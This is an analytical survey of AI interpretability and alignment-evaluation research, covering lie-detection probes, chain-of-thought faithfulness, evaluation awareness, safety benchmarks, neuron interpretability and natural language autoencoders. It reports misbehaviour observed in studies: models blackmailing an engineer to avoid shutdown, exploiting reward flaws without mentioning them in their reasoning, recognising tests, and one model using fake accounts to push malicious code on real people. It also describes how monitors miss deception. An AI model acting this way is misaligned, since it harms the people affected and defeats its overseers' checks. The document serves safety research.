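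Clues were available in 2022, when Burns and colleagues reported that a standard statistical method, which finds the direction along which the activations differ most, often worked too. According to a later calculation that Farquhar and colleagues cite, this method was 97–98% as effective as CCS, so the logical consistency that CCS is named for contributed very little. Adding a random word to the prompts would also have been easy at the time, and other researchers did it within a year.

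*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair the method by grouping the activations and normalising each group separately, which removes features like "Banana" but can't help distinguish a model's knowledge from a character's.

### Deception probes on broader tests

Many researchers went back to labelled data. They used examples in which a model had been told to lie to train probes that recognise lying, rather than probes that recognise what is true. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained such a probe on simple pairs of honest and dishonest responses from Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading. Its AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

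They judged this promising but not good enough for a robust defence. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, a probe with those error rates would catch at least 95 of them but raise about 10,000 false alarms.

A larger problem is that the scores depend on which lies the researchers collect. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) assembled *Liars' Bench*, a set of more than 70,000 honest and dishonest responses from four open models. The lies vary in the model's reason for lying and in their subject, such as the world or the model itself. Existing detectors systematically missed some kinds, especially those that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation alone. A probe would be most useful for these lies, because a person or another model can catch the rest by reading.

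A probe in *Rift* (2026) separated a small model's lies from its honest answers perfectly, but the researchers point out that it may have learned to recognise the prompt template. The model gave honest and false answers to 12 questions each in geography, science and history, and the probe, trained on history, had an AUC of 1.000 in all three subjects. Every request for a lie began by proposing a game of fiction, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question. A stricter test would train the probe on one way of asking for lies and test it on another.

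*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ mainly in the examples used to train them. One was trained on bare factual statements and can perform poorly when such statements appear in a chat. Another reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether its last answer was a lie. Several that their developers call deception probes were trained on data that only distinguish lies from true statements, although people can also deceive without saying anything false. The study tests all eight on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and its subtitle lists role-play failures as one of its two main findings.

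Role-play is difficult for a lie detector because it is unclear whether the detector should count it as lying. A model playing a flat-earther says false things, and its activations may well contain the true shape of the earth, but it isn't deceiving anyone. Farquhar and colleagues had warned about much the same confusion between a model's knowledge and a character's.

Researchers have responded by giving each probe a narrower task. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception, and *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) looks for separate directions for what a model knows and which persona it has adopted. Both steps are reasonable, but specialised probes protect only against the kinds of deception that someone thought to include. None of these tests establishes how well a probe would work on a model that deceives people for its own reasons, because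 in most of them researchers told the model to lie or put it in a situation that called for lying.

### Written reasoning and the hint experiments

Language models often do better at hard problems if they write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Safety researchers can read this text much more easily than activations. They want it to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer. A plausible argument that reaches the right answer is an unreliable proxy for faithfulness, because a model could produce one after settling on its answer in some other way.

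Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), more than a year before companies began selling models trained to reason at length. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with prompts that biased them towards a particular answer. In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, the correct option in every worked example was (A). The biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers then read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

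In the same year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic altered models' written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning. The effect varied widely between tasks, and on most of them larger models relied on their written reasoning less.

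Anthropic's researchers repeated the hint experiment on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. Others should have caused concern, such as a message giving an answer and saying it came from unauthorised access to a system. When the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint, and they corrected the results for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

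Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the low rates weren't a result of the models writing too little. Further training that rewarded correct answers made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first, but its faithfulness score levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. The researchers also trained models in settings with a deliberate flaw that let them earn reward without solving the task. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

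Hint experiments may make written reasoning look less useful for monitoring than it is. Copying a professor's answer takes no thought, so a model can do it without writing anything down. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, ran similar experiments with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. Their reasoning then almost always showed that they were using the hint. If this holds more widely, monitors that read reasoning will be better at catching plans with many steps than influences that require no reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring because the behaviour people worry about most would need planning, at least in current models.

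Because of these early results, few researchers assumed that a chain of thought was a transparent record of a model's reasoning. In July 2025, researchers from several rival companies jointly described it as a fragile opportunity and asked developers to measure how well people could monitor it and to publish the results. Relying on this monitoring was a reasonable risk to take knowingly, because it required almost no extra resources, its faults were documented, and everyone could see what would have to be measured again.

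The answer changes from one generation of models to the next. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that their newer models' reasoning was harder to monitor or that the models wrote it out less often. When a model writes out its reasoning less often, a faithfulness score covers fewer of its tasks. If a model now writes out its reasoning in only half of its tasks, and that reasoning is faithful in 90% of those, a reader gets a faithful account in 45% of all tasks, even though the score is still 90%.

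### Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score

In a behavioural test, researchers put a model in a fictional dilemma and record what it does, without trying to determine what it believes. In Anthropic's best-known scenario, a model working for a company learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds emails showing that the engineer is having an affair. A misaligned model uses the affair to blackmail the engineer.

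Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% on such tests became roughly 8% when Anthropic's researchers steered the model against its awareness of being tested. They could get a direction for that awareness by comparing texts that seem like a test with similar texts that seem real:

v = average activation on test-like texts − average activation on realistic texts

Subtracting v should make the dilemma seem more real to the model. Nothing else changes, so the subtraction must cause the difference in behaviour.

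It is less certain that the loss of awareness caused this. Texts that seem like tests probably differ from realistic ones in other ways, and v will contain all of these differences. For example, a model that notices something odd may become more cautious in general, and subtracting v could remove that caution along with the suspicion. Steering can also damage a model. Subtracting random directions of the same size is the natural baseline for damage, but this wouldn't show whether v also contains caution. On the other hand, if some awareness survived the subtraction, the true rate would be above 8%.

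For these reasons, 8% isn't a good estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in a real situation of this kind. The result is much stronger as evidence against the 0% score, because a score that depends on the model recognising the test can't show how the model behaves when it doesn't think it's being tested.

The perfect score also had a more ordinary explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to those in the test, and that the model still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training.

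### Training on the test and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues used the dilemmas to compare ways of training a model to behave better. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which had finished its initial training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so they couldn't have been in that training data. They scored each method by the model's average rate of misbehaviour in three dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

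The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation, but this helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation. To get such responses, the researchers added an instruction such as "You are deeply committed to honesty" while generating them, then removed it before training.

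In the last dataset in the table below, unlike the others, a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model has no opportunity to do anything wrong itself.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
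| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The larger set of test-like dilemmas and the advice do equally well on this score. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas didn't improve results on held-out audits, while the model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of the audit. The researchers conclude that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

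The content of the advice mattered more than the format. In a last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, close to where it had started. In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well, none of which resembled the test. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

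This clearly shows that the same score can mean two different things depending on how a model achieved it. Keeping some tests out of the training data made this possible and took little effort.

The evidence for the better method has limits too. The researchers used the same dilemmas to choose among many datasets and to score the winner, so some of the winner's advantage will be luck. The audit is a partial check on this, but a model that had become better at recognising tests could do well on both the dilemmas and the audit. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 0% on the dilemmas, would choose to do something catastrophic.

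### Safety benchmarks and general ability

A new model may get a better safety score just because it is more capable overall. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for this effect across many safety benchmarks. They gave dozens of language models ordinary ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined each model's results into one number. They chose the weights using principal component analysis, which finds the single combination that captures the most variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between this number and each safety score.

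The correlation with capability was high for several well-known benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgements. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by training a larger model. Other benchmarks, including some for bias and resistance to jailbreaks, had little correlation with capability. On WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers report this correlation and focus on benchmarks where it is low.

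A benchmark's correlation with general ability is best used to reject claims of safety progress that general ability would explain. A property that correlates highly with ability can still matter. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off, though the property may not need much work from safety researchers. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, because random scores wouldn't correlate with ability either. Heat-map researchers had the same problem when they found that pure noise got an excellent score on a randomisation test.

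The wider question is whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, which psychologists call *construct validity*. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Such checks matter because, on a benchmark of 200 questions, a model that gets about half right has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a rival's three-point lead could easily be chance.

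The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, and its figures don't measure how many gave wrong results. But they suggest that safety researchers aren't unusually careless, and that publication standards for benchmarks are too low to justify relying on a published benchmark for a decision about a dangerous model.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

By 2026, Anthropic was using alignment tests for that kind of decision. Its risk reports argue that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, partly because they behave well when tested. In March, METR reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, relying on the fact that people had already used the model for weeks without serious trouble. But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was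 sensitive enough, in part because models can recognise evaluations.

That summer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were better at recognising tests. A behavioural score can't distinguish between these explanations,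 and steering against evaluation awareness would help only as far as one trusts the steering.

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment, but lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

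Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

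Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is more damaging than a disagreement about the current level of risk, because a good result is only reassuring if a dangerous model would have got a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned and that safe models always pass. If the assessment catches nine in ten misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only three in ten, because the others recognise the test or it doesn't cover their particular problem, a pass lowers the chance to about 7%.

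## Single neurons re-examined, and activations put into words, 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped publish the original evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, wrote that he and his colleagues had misread that evidence. Other researchers then tested neurons in current language models and found them easier to understand than most of the field had assumed, though critics showed that some of the results depended on what the researchers counted. In May, Anthropic had tried another alternative to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which was to train language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

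### The car among the dog neurons

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a *circuit*, a group of connected neurons, in the image model InceptionV1. A car feature seemed to spread into neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of these neurons, and that later neurons would recover it. Their 2020 article used this circuit to introduce superposition.

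Cammarata now writes that nothing later in the network uses that combination. He regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation, never saw another like it, and knows of no other published example. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that OpenAI considered buying or partnering with, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

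Correcting the reading of this one circuit removes an example that, in Cammarata's account, helped convince much of the field that real networks use superposition. It doesn't refute superposition, because the toy models of 2022 had shown that networks can use it.

### Retraining InceptionV1

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture, and says weak tools made the problem look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

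He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks used superposition when they ran short of neurons, the smaller versions should have put more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Larger versions had several neurons for specific cars in place of that one.

When he retrained the original architecture, the deep layers came out messy again. He tracked the least readable neurons he could find and saw them expand into neighbouring concepts, a pattern he calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

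The size and data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that architecture made InceptionV1's last layer hard to read. It is weaker evidence about language models, because superposition works best for rare features, and a photograph classifier probably has far fewer of these to store than a language model.

### The 90% estimate

Neurons in most current language models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input x and multiplies them, after passing one through SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU:

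activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The first factor is a gate that is nearly closed when g·x is very negative. The second can have either sign, so researchers count two *poles* for each neuron.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2–4%. By contrast, in 2023 the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

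These numbers come from different models, tools and definitions, so they don't show how much neurons have changed. The 2026 figure counts a neuron with one clear function at each pole as two successes, even though that neuron has two functions. The figure also depends on how many weak activations the researchers include, whereas Bricken and colleagues' rater looked at each neuron's full range of activations.

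Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices, and gave one only because early reviewers wanted a rough number. He argues that when a neuron activates weakly, it is mostly responding to things related to its main subject. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His audit tool reported that this neuron had unrelated functions too, but the tool had examined only the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often responding to the word "boat" coming next.

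That explanation is plausible, but people who look hard enough for a link between two things can often find one. A fairer audit would use raters who don't know whether they are looking at a neuron or a random direction.

### Predicting what a neuron does

Goodfire's November 2026 paper relies less on this kind of judgement. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of its many separate groups of neurons. For each token, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen groups and set the rest to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%, so the model depends mostly on strong activations.

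They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later parts of the model use its output, and grouped the neuron's activity into *modes* based on these connections. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic.

AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

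- A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. These predictions repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model wrote text from the description, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

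The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to rule out. The description "ships" would pass even if the neuron responded only to the Titanic. The prediction test is harder, since it measures the effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations.

The paper also includes random directions as baselines. These matter because SAEs with random directions scored surprisingly well in earlier tests. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Neurons deserve special attention only if they clearly do better than random directions on the same tests.

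The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) objected in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that results like these depend on the text researchers sample. Safety researchers care most about new and unexpected behaviour, so the critic wanted tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The critic also proposed testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline, which is just reading the prompt.

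### Neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the allowed rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and found how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

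| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so anyone who wants to read a model's whole computation has more neurons to deal with. Explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that neuron circuits can be small and accurate.

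Goodfire had also left one group of neurons in its model untouched, the *shared expert*, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, and 12% when all the neurons were ranked together. The model is still sparse, but both shares are higher than the headline figure.

The router may also make neurons look cleaner. If it sends mostly similar tokens to a group, every neuron in that group will seem specialised. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token. It also hasn't tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

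### Reading a neuron by its output

An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. In work published on 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied what this vector contributes to the model's output, whereas most earlier work had studied which texts activate the neuron.

To read the vector they used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced that July. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains, the method nudges the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer moves, and averages the response over many texts to get a matrix J. For a neuron that adds the vector v, the score for each token t is then

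score(t) = uₜ · Jv

where uₜ is the vector that the model uses to calculate the score of token t. High-scoring tokens are the words that the neuron makes more likely.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output has one simple function, which its automatic description doesn't mention. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

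This partly changes the question. The original complaint was that an active neuron reveals little about what the model is processing, and that is still true of the "John" neuron. Researchers can rely on it to explain why the model wrote "John", but not to detect password cracking. The 1% figure therefore doesn't contradict earlier reports that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

Shone and Dunlap revisited two other reasons for giving up on neurons. One was that layers seem to represent concepts differently, but neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. The other was that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

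*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason for caution about reading vectors this way. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. The J-lens gives a vector the same reading at every strength, so it would miss these differences. However, Hewitt trained his vector to behave this way, and ordinary neurons may not.

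### Neurons against trained tools

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words they make more likely. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the chosen neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

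SAEs had also performed worse than trained classifiers, and they take a great deal of compute to train, whereas neurons are already part of the model. Neurons could therefore be a sensible choice when nobody has labelled examples, or when a researcher wants a quick first look. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned model organisms by comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning, which requires access to the earlier version of the model.

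### Superposition in the residual stream

Neurons could be readable even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons. She gives four reasons:

- If superposition were everywhere, overlapping features would interfere with one another and create too much noise.
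- The residual stream has much more need for compression. In the largest Gemma 3 model, for example, about 1.3 million neurons across all layers write to a stream of 5,376 numbers.
- Correcting the errors from interference would probably take more of the network's capacity than superposition saves.
- A Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components found fewer working components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, while superposition in neurons should produce more.

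Linsefors presents this as her current belief. If she is right, Bricken and colleagues had a mistaken reason for training SAEs on neuron activations in 2023. But Anthropic trained its 2024 SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream, where the problem they were meant to solve would still exist.

Superposition in the stream would also make clean neurons harder to use. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assumed that neurons are polysemantic and studied what happens when a model's parts communicate through a stream with too few dimensions. A large weight can then connect two unrelated parts that are never active together. Someone tracing circuits from the weights could mistake this for a real connection, even if they understood every neuron perfectly.

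### Was it a mistake to move away from neurons?

To settle this, researchers would have to apply the 2026 tools to the networks studied between 2020 and 2023. If the neurons in the 2023 one-layer model turned out to be readable, the old tools had failed to show it. If not, the earlier researchers had described their networks correctly, and the architecture has improved since.

The evidence on image models favours the second explanation, because Cammarata got messy layers again when he retrained the original InceptionV1. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found that neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

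Nobody in 2020 had AI agents that could run experiments on thousands of neurons, so researchers can be excused for skipping tests that needed them. But even without those agents, they could have checked whether later neurons recovered the information about cars from the dog neurons, and they could have looked for a second example before treating the first as canonical.

The evidence of a mistake would be stronger if neurons matched SAE latents in a current model, with blind raters, equal effort on both and the same rule about weak activations. Anthropic's rougher comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 favoured latents, but it used automated measures that scored neurons by their inputs and have since proved unreliable. Still, it shows that SAE researchers rechecked neurons on a large model, which counts against calling the whole episode lock-in. So far, the evidence supports the narrower criticism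 that the field accepted superposition as the explanation too easily.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's dictionary with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it, z. The *reconstructor*, which contains only the earlier layers of the model, reads the text and tries to produce the original vector. Training makes the following error as small as possible on average:

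|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

The text doesn't have to be true, or even readable, for the reconstruction error to be low. In some early experiments the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text, after being asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in it. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting style. After training on the summaries, the NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

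The proxy metric is therefore the same as for SAEs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method with several tests of its usefulness. On five tasks where they knew what an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, though sometimes only slightly, as in one classification task where accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. They point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests compare NLAs with one another and not with simpler methods.

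The most direct test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on invented research about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the root cause of this behavior. With an NLA, the agent could find the cause without seeing any of the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen that happen with earlier tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test.

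This is the kind of comparison that SAEs lacked in 2024, but the conditions favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it and the SAE at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs from a later layer didn't mention reward models. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also adjusted the grading to credit evidence from inside the model. When the agent could search the early training data, which contained the invented research, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

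NLAs have also led to a discovery that the researchers could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses.

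### Invented explanations

NLAs make false claims at a substantial rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens.

The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. One reason may be that a false detail can still help the reconstructor. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still indicates that the text is about Korean history. Consistent with this, deleting false but relevant claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting irrelevant ones, though the pattern was noisy.

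Researchers can check claims about a passage by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking this way. The verbaliser is a full language model and might infer things that aren't in the activation. For example, the NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised Anthropic's blackmail scenario as a test, although it didn't write this. But the verbaliser began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it might have recognised the test itself from whatever the activation contained about the scenario.

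Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these readings in three ways. In the first two checks, the NLA reported awareness of being tested more often on tests than in real use, and generally less often when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. A verbaliser relying only on the subject matter could produce both patterns. The third check is more convincing because they left the prompt unchanged. They steered the model towards or away from the awareness, and the NLA's reports rose and fell accordingly. This shows that the NLA can detect the steered direction in the activations, but not how often the model really suspects a test. They recommend using the reports only to compare one test with another, and say that linear probes, or asking the model, might work too.

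NLAs also take a lot of compute to run, since the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Covering every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which ones to examine. On the blackmail test, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response, and the NLA detected awareness less often than it appeared explicitly in the model's output.

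## How the research teams changed course, and who disagrees, 2025–2026

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). That December, it announced that over the previous year it had moved more broadly from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to choosing projects by whether they made measurable progress on a safety problem. Anthropic's team announced a similar shift in December 2026, mostly for different reasons. Some researchers think the new approach has its own weaknesses, and others still want to understand networks completely.

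### Why DeepMind cut back its SAE research

The team acted because other groups' tests of SAEs had gone as badly as its own. Google DeepMind later stressed that SAEs could still be useful for finding unexpected things, such as signs that a model plans ahead. But it thought that researchers who already know what they are looking for would do better to build a dataset for it, and that SAEs weren't useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

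The judgement about investment is harder to check than the experiments, because it depends on what else the same people could have done. One comparison supports it. When Anthropic's researchers wanted to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, their best tool was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs didn't beat it, although researchers had developed them partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

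The DeepMind team criticizes how it worked in 2024. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little either way about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It showed that the method still ran on the most advanced models and found designs that rebuilt activations more accurately, but it couldn't say how low the error had to be or what a lower error would let anyone do. With hindsight, the team would have tested SAEs on practical tasks much sooner. It learned more from the failure of its SAE probes on unfamiliar prompts than from the reconstruction scores.

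Researchers at Anthropic had described a related problem in January 2024, in the same update where they based their plans partly on their recent SAE results. Before turning to language models, they had tried SAEs on tiny networks that classify handwritten digits. They hoped to find a point after which adding latents barely reduced the reconstruction error, because this might have shown how many real features there were, but they found no such point. The latents looked interpretable but could have been just clusters of similar digits. The researchers wrote that their newer work also lacked clear evidence of "true features", and they scaled SAEs up knowing that this question was open.

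### North Stars and proxy tasks

Google DeepMind published its new strategy on 1 December 2025. The team's priority is to help artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do) go well. Nobody can experiment on future systems, so researchers choose a *North Star*, a narrower goal that would help, and a *proxy task*, which has a measurable result and can be attempted on today's models. If the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently in tests, one proxy task is to find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour.

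The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make researchers more confident that they were closer to the North Star. Reconstruction error fails this test because the team can't name a goal that reducing it would clearly advance.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, started from a problem in fine-tuning, where training data sometimes contain a misleading pattern that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. Their proxy task was to train a model on data in which every example had such a pattern, and to stop the model from learning the pattern without changing the data. Several ideas failed, but removing the directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations worked.

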